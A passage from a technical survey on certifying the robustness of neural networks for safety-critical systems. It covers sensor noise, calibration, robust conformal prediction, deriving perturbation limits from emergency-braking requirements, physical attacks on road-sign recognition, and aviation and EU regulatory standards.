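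Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the input space, so an engineer may need far fewer tests to cover them. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three assumptions about which inputs count: all inputs, those that satisfy stated constraints, or those that a probability distribution produces. Methods based on automated reasoning usually assume the first, and sampling methods usually assume the last. An engineer need not prepare every certificate in advance, because a program can compute one for each image as it arrives. Izza and Marques-Silva's conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" is therefore too strong in general, though it is right about strict label resilience at every input.

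### Noisy sensor readings

Suppose a camera records an image x', but without noise it would have recorded x, which is less than ε away from x'. If the network is ε-resilient at x', it gives both images the same label, so the noise has not affected the decision. This holds even if nobody has tested the network on an image near x. With a Lipschitz certificate, checking resilience at x' takes little more computation than running the network once.

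A Lipschitz constant also limits the error in a numerical output. The two-unit network from the worked example has a constant of 2, so a sensor error of at most 0.05 in each coordinate changes z by at most 0.1. For the reading (0.8, 0.8), z is 1.6 and the noise-free value must lie between 1.5 and 1.7. This range is above the threshold of 1, so the network would also output "obstacle" without the noise. For (0.52, 0.52), z is 1.04 and the noise-free value could be between 0.94 and 1.14, so the label could be due to noise.

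Such bounds carry over to the next component. If a controller with a Lipschitz constant of 3 turns z into a brake setting, the sensor error changes that setting by at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Rueß and Burton include this kind of propagation along chains of computation as a step in their engineering approach. But multiplying worst cases can produce a very loose bound in a long chain.

For labels, the reduction shows up in the entropy. If 5% of the noisy readings of a scene get the other label, the entropy is

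−0.95 · log2(0.95) − 0.05 · log2(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits.

If the noise always stays inside a ball on which the network has label resilience, it gives every reading the same label, so the entropy of the label is zero.

Real noise often has no strict limit. Suppose each of a million pixels has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255. A given pixel has about a two in a billion chance of being off by more than 6/255, so about 0.2% of images have at least one such pixel. A two-class network that is resilient for ε = 6/255 at the noise-free image therefore changes its label in at most about 0.2% of noisy images, and the entropy of its label is at most about 0.02 bits.

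A network can be stable under random noise without being resilient. If an engineer can simulate the noise, testing on noisy copies of an image is simpler than checking resilience. If 1,000 random copies all get the same label, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all such copies would get a different one. Resilience is more useful when the distribution of the noise is unknown or an attacker chooses the perturbation.

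### Confidence and accuracy

A classifier's confidence is supposed to indicate how uncertain its prediction is. A network is well calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into groups B_k by confidence and averages the mismatch:

Σ_k (|B_k| / N) · |accuracy of B_k − average confidence of B_k|.

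Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether calibration is better at more resilient inputs. They attacked ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and recorded the size of the ℓ2 perturbation that changed the predicted label of each test image. They sorted the images by this size into ten equal groups. Accuracy and confidence both rose with resilience. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, generally by more for the less resilient images, and the calibration error was close to zero in the most resilient groups. ImageNet was a partial exception, because predictions for its least resilient images were also relatively well calibrated.

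Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times from different random starting weights. The predicted probabilities varied much more between runs for the least resilient images. Rueß and Burton mention such disagreement between retrained networks as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so a small resilience radius is also a warning sign of this uncertainty.

These results come from comparing images within one network, so they do not show that making a network more resilient improves its calibration. A comparison of training methods gives some reason to doubt that it does. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points.

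| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Adversarial training with lowered confidence (CCAT) | 2.37 | 7.95 |
| Rescaling the scores after training | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Averaging several ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 |
| Softer training labels for less resilient images | 0.64 | 2.27 |

CCAT trains the network on adversarial examples, but to be less confident about them. It hardly changed the calibration error on CIFAR-10 and increased it on CIFAR-100. Standard adversarial training might do better or worse. The last row is Qin and colleagues' method, which trains the network to be less certain about images that are easy to attack. It uses measured resilience as information about uncertainty but doesn't try to increase it. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise or weather effects, it lowered the average calibration error from 16.7 to 6.4 points.

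### Prediction sets under perturbation

Instead of one label, a classifier can return a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The usual method is conformal prediction. It needs n labelled calibration images that the network has not trained on, and a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits image x badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives y. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

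1. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration image.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold Q.
3. For a new image, return every label with a score of at most Q.

With 99 calibration images, Q is the 90th smallest score. If Q is 0.7, the set contains every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. The score is therefore at most Q, and the set contains the true label, with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces large sets.

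An attack on the new image breaks its symmetry with the calibration images. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured how often prediction sets with a 90% target still contained the true label under attack.

| Images | ε (ℓ2) | Ordinary sets | Sets from smoothed scores, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 27.3% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 29.2% | 87.1% |
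| ImageNet | 0.25 | 38.0% | 88.1% |

The smoothed scores use randomised smoothing and come from networks trained on noisy images. These more stable scores recovered most of the lost coverage without any change to the rule.

To guarantee 90% coverage, Gendler and colleagues also raise the threshold from Q to Q + M, where M is an upper bound on how much a perturbation smaller than ε can raise a score. If the true label's score on the clean image is at most Q, its score on the perturbed image is at most Q + M, so the label stays in the set. For smoothed scores, M is the bound ε/σ from randomised smoothing. This use of output-similarity resilience is perhaps the clearest support for the claim that resilience reduces uncertainty, because the more resilient the score is, the less the threshold has to rise and the fewer labels the set needs.

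The original method estimates the smoothed score from a limited number of noisy copies without allowing for the estimation error. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) added a correction for this error. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) obtained smaller prediction sets on CIFAR-10 with 150 copies per image, where earlier methods needed around 10,000. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the number to one. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and Kuipers, 2024) replaced smoothing with a verifier, which extends the guarantee to the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and to numerical outputs.

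Valid sets can still be too large to be useful. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) built networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, for which M can be computed by multiplication. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 in ℓ2 and a coverage target of 90%, their sets contained an average of 111 of the 1,000 classes. In the same comparison, the smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) returned all 1,000 classes for every image, which is valid but uninformative. It used 1,024 noisy copies per image, and more copies might have produced smaller sets.

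If all classes in a set are equally likely, narrowing the set from 1,000 classes to 111 lowers the entropy from 10.0 to 6.8 bits. But this reduction is for a very small perturbation, and a user would still have 111 candidates. A braking system has only two classes, so a set containing both does not reduce uncertainty.

Massena and colleagues also show how to keep the smaller ordinary sets and bound how far their coverage can fall under attack. They compute the bounds from a separate sample of images, and the bounds hold for all values of ε at once with high probability. Gendler and colleagues had proposed a similar bound, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in its proof, which used the calibration images both to construct the sets and to bound their coverage.

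Work from 2026 still depends on resilience. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), extending the guarantee from coverage to other kinds of loss requires finding the worst-case loss around every calibration image, which is itself a certification problem. For computer-network traffic, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) instead computes the score from a representation that the attack cannot change. The score is then perfectly resilient to that attack, and the guarantee is exact.

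All these guarantees hold on average over the inputs. If foggy images are 1% of the total, the sets could miss the true label on every one of them and still contain it for 90% of all images.

### From resilience to a failure rate

A safety engineer ultimately needs to know how often the network will be wrong in use. Resilience results can contribute to that estimate if the engineer also knows how often different inputs occur. Divide the input space into cells, and let w_i be the probability that an input falls into cell i and q_i the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The failure rate is then

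Σ_i w_i · q_i.

A cell adds nothing to the failure rate if the network gives the same label throughout the cell, that label is correct at the centre, and the true class does not change within it. For a cell without a proof, we cautiously set q_i = 1, which assumes that the network fails on every input there. The failure rate is therefore at most the total probability of the cells that are unproved or known to be wrong.

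In the example with 50 cells, suppose the network is correct in the 49 proved cells. If inputs are spread evenly across the cells, the failure rate is at most 2%. If only one input in 10,000 falls into the unproved cell, which contains the border, the failure rate is at most 0.01% with the same proofs. Sampling inside that cell could lower the estimate further, since the network probably gets some of those inputs right.

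The frequencies w_i are difficult to estimate. For images, there are far too many cells to estimate each one, and the distribution changes with the weather and the location. To show with 95% confidence that unproved cells occur less than once in a billion inputs, one would need about three billion independent inputs, none of them in an unproved cell. Rueß and Burton give one hazardous event in 10^9 units of operating time as an example of a tolerable limit.

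A wrong label does not always cause an accident. Rueß and Burton relate the two with Bayes' rule. If faults in perception are the only possible cause of a system failure, then

P(failure) = P(failure, given a fault) · P(fault).

If a fault occurs in one of 10,000 inputs and one fault in 50 causes an accident, there is one accident per 500,000 inputs. Resilience can lower the probability of a fault, but it might also make the remaining faults more dangerous. For example, a braking system receives many similar images of the same pedestrian. A sensitive network's wrong "clear" may disappear in the next image, but a resilient network can repeat the mistake from image to image, and a majority vote over several images would then not correct it.

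### Changes that a resilient network should notice

The calculation above assumed that the true class stays the same within each cell. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this assumption can fail at perturbation sizes for which networks already have certificates. They looked for small perturbations that change an image's true class but not the network's label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had described such failures without limiting the size of the change.

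To find such changes on MNIST, they took a test digit and searched slightly rotated or shifted training images of other digits for the closest match. They then moved the test digit towards that match as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand for each metric. Forty people classified the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

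| Changes to the digit | Successful |
|---|---|
| Automatic, ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞ | 21% |
| Automatic, ε = 0.4 in ℓ∞ | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞ | 26% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 in ℓ∞ | 88% |

One network was proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under every perturbation up to ε = 0.4. It agreed with people's labels on 63% of the images altered automatically at this size, but on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which was no longer right for most of the digits altered by hand.

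Training for resilience made this problem worse. Among automatically generated changes at ε = 0.4 that gave the digit a new class, an ordinary network's labels matched the people's labels in 51% of cases. The labels of a network adversarially trained with ε = 0.3 matched in 16%. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but networks trained against larger perturbations consistently did worse. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary one.

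The result also qualifies the measurements by Yang and colleagues, who found that MNIST images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart in ℓ∞. Tramèr and colleagues produced recognisable digits of another class within 0.3 of a test image. MNIST contains no images of different classes this close together, so a network can learn to ignore these differences without losing accuracy on the test set.

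MNIST is an extreme case because researchers use unusually large values of ε for it. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem with other images once networks tolerate larger perturbations. They cite experiments in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 to 32/255, three to four times the usual limit of 8/255, changed what people saw in CIFAR-10 images.

For a road camera, even a small limit on the size of changes can be large enough to allow a pedestrian to be erased. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 1,000 of an image's million pixels and differs from the background by 0.3 in each. Erasing the pedestrian is a change of 0.3 × √1,000 ≈ 9.5 in ℓ2, while brightening the whole image by 0.01 is a change of 10. A network that is ℓ2-resilient to all changes of size up to 10 must therefore also be resilient to erasing the pedestrian. In ℓ∞, erasing the pedestrian is a much larger change (0.3) than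 the brightening (0.01). But in fog, the pedestrian might differ from the background by only 0.02, so ℓ∞-resilience to all changes up to 8/255 ≈ 0.031 would again include resilience to erasing the pedestrian.

Finding a better metric, which would solve the problem, is as hard as the original task. Tramèr and colleagues call a metric aligned with the true classes if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a metric could classify perfectly with one labelled example per class by choosing the class of the nearest example.

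The mismatch also produces false alarms, in which a verifier reports a violation even though an expert would accept the network's answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) counted such cases among the counterexamples that a leading verifier found for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In one of them, the perturbation turned a 0 into a shape that also resembles a 6, and the network answered "6". The study used 9 or 13 other classifiers in place of an expert and accepted any label that about 30% of them chose. By this standard, 5.7% of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples and 3.4% of the 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples were false alarms.

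Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples for one network per dataset by eye. They found 79 false alarms among 695 for MNIST (11%) and 35 among 615 for CIFAR-10 (6%) that the substitute had missed. About nine in ten reported violations were therefore genuine errors at the perturbation size used for both networks, 0.03. They also tried a looser requirement, which lets the network choose any label that the other classifiers accept for the original image. On the same MNIST network, this raised the number of images with a proof only from 294 to 307 out of 993.

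## Evidence from physical tests, engineering projects and safety standards

The resilience a network needs depends on the system around it. For emergency braking, an engineer can derive the required ε from the distance the car must keep. Tests on commercial vehicles suggest that a whole system can withstand perturbations that fool research networks. Aviation engineers have started using proofs of local resilience as certification evidence, but the main standards and laws do not prescribe a value of ε.

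### From safe states to a resilience requirement

Rueß and Burton start from a set S of states that engineers know to be safe, which they call the safety envelope. Emergency braking (EB) from any state in S must lead only to states in S, written EB(S) ⊆ S.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), can slow down by a = 8 m/s² and must stop at least 2 m short of the obstacle. Its braking distance is v²/(2a) = 25 m. S then consists of the states in which the gap g to the obstacle satisfies

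g ≥ v²/(2a) + 2.

At 20 m/s, this means a gap of at least 27 m. While the car brakes, both sides of the inequality shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts braking inside S stays inside S. If the camera takes ten images per second, the car covers 2 m between images, so the controller has to brake whenever an image shows a gap below 29 m. Otherwise the gap would be below 27 m at the next image.

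The next step is to work out what the controller needs from perception. Suppose that the network estimates the gap, and the controller brakes if the estimate is 32 m or less. The weakest precondition of the controller, wp(controller)(S), is the largest set of perception outputs for which the car stays in S. An obstacle closer than 29 m needs an estimate of at most 32 m, while for a more distant obstacle any estimate is safe. Rueß and Burton require that

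for every x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S).

In this example, the estimate may be at most 3 m too high. If it is off by up to 1 m on noise-free images, that leaves 2 m for error caused by sensor noise. The network therefore needs output-similarity resilience with δ = 2 m at images of obstacles closer than 29 m, for an ε at least as large as the camera's error. If its Lipschitz constant is 100 m per unit of ℓ∞, the network has this resilience for ε up to 2/100 = 0.02, or about five grey levels out of 255.

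A controller that brakes earlier can tolerate more noise:

| Controller brakes at an estimate of | Noise may add | Largest ε | Farthest obstacle that may trigger braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 2 m | 0.02 | 35 m |
| 35 m | 5 m | 0.05 | 41 m |
| 40 m | 10 m | 0.10 | 51 m |

A higher threshold also causes braking for obstacles that are still far away. Rueß and Burton point out that wrongful emergency braking can itself cause severe harm, so the threshold cannot rise indefinitely.

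The same reasoning applies when engineers update the controller but keep the network. The new controller is safe if it tolerates every output that the old one tolerated, which means wp(old)(S) ⊆ wp(new)(S). Raising the threshold from 32 m to 35 m meets this condition, but lowering it to 31 m does not. Rueß and Burton print the reverse inclusion, apparently by mistake, since the lower threshold would then pass and the higher one would fail.

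Braking distance also depends on the road surface. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the braking distance is 50 m, and a car that brakes only when it estimates the obstacle to be 32 m away will hit it even if the estimate is perfect. Rueß and Burton therefore want safety envelopes to adapt to changing conditions, but acknowledge that engineers still know very little about how to construct them systematically.

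The most doubtful step in the derivation is the assumption that the network is accurate to within 1 m on noise-free images. Resilience cannot establish this, because its definition does not compare outputs with true values. An engineer has to support the assumption with tests, which cannot cover every image that an obstacle 28 m away might produce.

### A contract between sensors and network

Cheng and colleagues propose using a perturbation bound as a contract. The sensors must keep their errors within the bound, and the network must tolerate every error within it. Separate teams can then design the sensors and the network, and a replacement sensor only has to meet the same bound.

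The smallest network, which steers a simulated agent, takes 27 inputs from nine sensors. For one of its outputs and α = 1.5, the bound is 0.7666 in ℓ1, so the sensors meet the contract if the absolute errors of all 27 values add up to less than 0.7666. They always meet it if each value is off by less than 0.7666/27 ≈ 0.0284. They also meet it if one faulty sensor's three values are each off by 0.25 and the other 24 values are exact.

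The guarantee holds only if the network gives its chosen class at least 1.5 times the probability of any other class. Formally, this condition applies to the noise-free input, which the system never receives. An engineer can check it on the noisy reading instead, as with a resilience radius.

With α = 1.1, more inputs qualify, but the error in each value must stay below 0.0057. Cheng and colleagues also used k = 2, which lets one other class overtake the chosen one. A braking system with the classes "obstacle" and "clear" would need k = 1, which makes the error bound either the same or smaller.

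An ℓ1 contract suits a few separate sensors better than a camera. A total error of 0.7666 spread over a million pixels allows each pixel an error of less than a millionth, while a single grey level is about 0.004. A camera contract therefore needs a bound in a metric such as ℓ∞.

Some sensor errors will exceed any useful limit. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare in video images and manhole covers that cause spurious radar reflections. For such cases, they describe an architecture that adds a conventional safe channel and a monitor, which switches to the safe channel when the AI channel outputs an unsafe action. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor and the safe channel, so the network needs less resilience.

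### Altered road signs and commercial vehicles

A limit on sensor noise does not cover a sticker placed on a road sign. Such an attack is harder than changing the pixels of a stored image because it has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes work by Athalye and colleagues on adversarial examples that still fool a network after shifts, rotations and 3D rendering.

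Physical attacks on research systems have often succeeded. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reviews tests in which printed patches and altered signs reliably caused misclassifications or steering errors under varying viewpoints and lighting. In one study it cites, Sato and colleagues showed that patches on the road surface could make an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

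Like one-pixel attacks, these changes are large in the ℓ∞ norm. A black sticker on a white sign can change the pixels it covers by almost 1, about 30 times the usual limit of 8/255. The physical tests are therefore evidence of sensitivity to visible, local changes, but only indirect evidence about the ε-resilience that verifiers check.

The attacks worked much less well on commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four models. Of 30 combinations, 28 failed, and the success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Some attacks still worked every time against particular functions.

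One likely reason is spatial memorization, the study's term for keeping a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore fool the network in every image from the first one in which the car could recognise the sign.

Suppose a car takes 17 images of a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each image, independently of the others. The chance that it hides the sign in all 17 is 0.9^17, or about 17%. Successive images are similar, so the results are not really independent, and the true figure would probably be higher, but still below 90%.

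Memory protects the car against one kind of failure but makes it more vulnerable to attacks that make it detect a sign that is not there. If such an attack works on only 10% of images, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 17 images is 1 − 0.9^17, or about 83%, and the car stores the false sign after a single success.

These results do not show that the networks in commercial cars are more resilient than research networks. The tests measured whole systems, and the attacks were developed on other models, so they may have transferred badly. Thirty combinations on four vehicle models are a small sample, and an attacker who knows about the memory could design a better attack.

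Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for the network's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a network miss objects more than 70% of the time, but could still fail to affect the car's behaviour once tracking, planning and control were included.

Nobody appears to have traced a recorded accident to a small perturbation. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which they attribute to a very rare combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle. The crash therefore involved an unusual scene rather than a small change to an ordinary one.

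The absence of such accidents is only weak evidence that small perturbations are harmless on the road, because investigators would struggle to recognise one. They would need the recorded images and the network. Finding a nearly identical image that the network classified correctly would be little evidence that a perturbation caused the accident. Attacks can change an ordinary network's answer within 8/255 of almost any image, so investigators would probably find such an image whatever the cause.

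### Local proofs as certification evidence

Aviation has gone further than most industries in trying to make resilience part of certification. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment supplier Collins Aerospace published a study of formal methods, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so an error does not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

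The project used formal and statistical methods to check data quality and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks and high-dimensional inputs.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on a Collins network that estimates bearing life. The team wanted to prove stability and monotonicity over the whole input space, but replaced each global property with local properties at the points of the test dataset. A verifier first computed guaranteed bounds, and simulations then searched for counterexamples.

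The method was practical, but the substitution weakens the result because local proofs at test points don't cover inputs that are far from all of those points. Kirov and colleagues left measuring how well the local properties approximate the global ones for future work.

The University of York publishes guidance for engineers who must argue that an autonomous system is safe. In the section on neural networks, *Verification of the learned model* by Grese and Pasareanu recommends several checks with the verifier Marabou. Their example is a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast.

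Besides ordinary label resilience, Grese and Pasareanu suggest checking "targeted robustness", which rules out only one wrong label. This fits the braking example, where a change from "obstacle" to "clear" can cause a collision but the opposite change causes needless braking. Their example is to prove that the network will not label a fast driver slow. Labelling a slow driver fast seems more dangerous, because the car may then hand over control too late for the driver to react.

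They also recommend changing one input at a time, with separate limits for increases and decreases. This shows which inputs affect the prediction most, but it misses failures that occur only when several inputs change at once, so it cannot replace a check of all inputs together.

To cover larger regions, Grese and Pasareanu group data points with the same label into clusters and verify a ball around the centre of each cluster. A system in operation can then check whether a new input lies inside one of these balls. Grese and Pasareanu expect the balls to be larger than those around single inputs, but report no measurements. A ball around a cluster's centre might not contain all of the cluster's points.

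Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou on networks that detect faults on board satellites, where repairs are costly and difficult. They measured how far an input could change before the output became unstable.

Resilience is only one of the properties that such projects need to check. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports on the verification of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. When another aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as intended. But at the minimum distance, it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft. A resilience check would have missed this mistake if the network made it for all nearby inputs.

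### Standards and law in late 2026

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of the international standard *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers the use of formal methods. It gives a methodology for assessing a network but does not set a minimum level of resilience for all networks, so an engineer who follows it still has to derive ε from the application.

EASA's guidance is specific to aviation. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, lists a roadmap in February 2020, a first concept paper in December 2021 and Issue 2 in March 2024. Issue 2, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, also covers systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. Issue 3 was open for comments by June 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*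 (2026).

The guidance sets objectives for "learning assurance", the part of development that deals with data, training and the trained model. One objective is to check that performance stays stable when inputs are noisy or corrupted. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives.

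The research report assigns overfitting to a task on generalisation and perturbations to a separate task on robustness and stability. This division agrees with the experiments on overfitting and sensitivity, where a network could perform well on new data and still be easy to attack. An engineer therefore needs evidence of both generalisation and robustness.

The aviation industry's own certification standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development in 2026, according to Kirov in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*. Its terms differ from those in most research papers. In Cofer's outline of the draft process, "stability" concerns small disturbances around training points, which makes it the closest match to ε-resilience. "Robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for. A supplier who reports "robustness" should therefore say which meaning applies.

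Cofer expected the first approvals to go to networks whose failure would have little effect and to small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. Developers of small networks for critical functions would have to demonstrate generalisation, stability and robustness. Cofer judged in 2023 that complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet these requirements. Verification results for image networks support this judgement, because they still cover only tiny parts of the input space.

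Rueß and Burton argue that ISO 26262, the established safety standard for road vehicles, cannot readily be applied to AI systems. They prefer a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. In the braking example, the case would combine the derivation of ε, a proof of resilience, tests of accuracy and measurements of camera noise. If any of these were missing, the others would not establish that the car brakes in time.

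Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not define resilience mathematically or require a formal proof.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but future rules under those laws must take its requirements into account.

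### Which misclassifications matter

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), Dreossi, Jha and Seshia argue that much of the research on adversarial examples is aimed at finding misclassifications without regard to whether they cause harm, although some matter far more than others. Rueß and Burton similarly call the safety relevance of adversarial analysis questionable when its effect on the whole system is unclear. In the braking example, any estimate is safe for an obstacle 60 m away, so a network could lack resilience at every image of such an obstacle without endangering anyone.

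Dreossi and colleagues instead start with the requirement on the whole system. In their version of emergency braking, the car must always stay at least 2 m from an obstacle. Testing this on all possible images is impossible, since a colour camera with 1,000 × 600 pixels can produce 256^1,800,000 of them. Their method narrows the search as follows:

1. Assume that the network is always right, and find the situations in which the system is safe.
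2. Assume that the network is always wrong, and find the situations in which the system is still safe.
3. Search for misclassifications only in situations that are safe under the first assumption but not under the second.
4. Simulate the whole system with each misclassification to see whether it violates the requirement.

With the numbers from the braking example and a three-second simulation, a car with perfect perception stays safe if the obstacle starts at least 27 m away. A car that never recognises the obstacle travels 60 m in that time, so it stays safe only if the obstacle starts at least 62 m away. The search can therefore concentrate on starting distances between 27 m and 62 m, where the network's mistakes can affect whether a violation occurs.

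Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on two image classifiers in a simulated braking system. They varied the position of another car and the brightness of the image. Some misclassified images were harmless because the other car was too far away. In another misclassified image, the car was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to make a violation possible.

The experiment supports the objection, since the same network made both harmful and harmless errors. But a sampled search can miss errors, so finding no violation does not prove that the system is safe. The result also depends on the requirement. A car that brakes constantly would meet a requirement never to come too close to an obstacle ahead, but it would be useless and would endanger the traffic behind.

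Seshia and colleagues propose semantic robustness as a way to bring the application into the definition of resilience itself. Let s be a description of a scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and let R(s) be the image that a rendering program produces from it. The network f is semantically robust if

for all scenes s and s' with s ≈ s': f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s')).

Moving a pedestrian by 10 cm is a small change to the scene, but it may change thousands of pixels by large amounts. Semantic robustness covers this case, whereas a proof for small ℓ∞ perturbations usually does not. Erasing a distant pedestrian in fog may alter the pixels only slightly, but because it changes the scene substantially, semantic robustness does not require the network's output to stay the same.

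*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* describes a step beyond semantic robustness, in which an input counts as adversarial only if it makes the whole system violate its specification. Semantic robustness compares two outputs of the network, and a difference between them may be harmless.

The constant-classifier argument also applies to scenes. A pedestrian can move off the road in steps of 10 cm, and if no step may change the label, the label will be the same on and off the road. Semantic robustness must therefore also require similar numerical outputs instead of equal labels, or allow exceptions near the borders between classes.

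It does not cover sensor noise either, unless the scene description or the renderer includes it. Noise makes two photographs of the same scene differ, but a fixed renderer produces only one image from each scene description. The renderer must also be realistic, since a network that is stable on synthetic images may behave differently on photographs. Seshia and colleagues describe the work on these scene descriptions as very preliminary.

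A bound on the network alone is thus still useful, provided the engineer derives it from the system. The objection to an ε of 8/255 chosen because other papers use it does not apply in the same way to an ε of 0.02 derived from a braking distance and a camera's measured noise. Such a bound also covers scenes that nobody thought to simulate, as long as the proof applies to the image the camera delivers.

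A contract also saves work when the system changes. If the camera is replaced, engineers only have to check that the new camera's noise stays below ε, instead of repeating simulations of the whole system. However, the contract may be stricter than safety requires. A network that fails to meet the limit on one image may still be safe in a car that takes another image a tenth of a second later, but only an analysis of the whole system can show whether it is.
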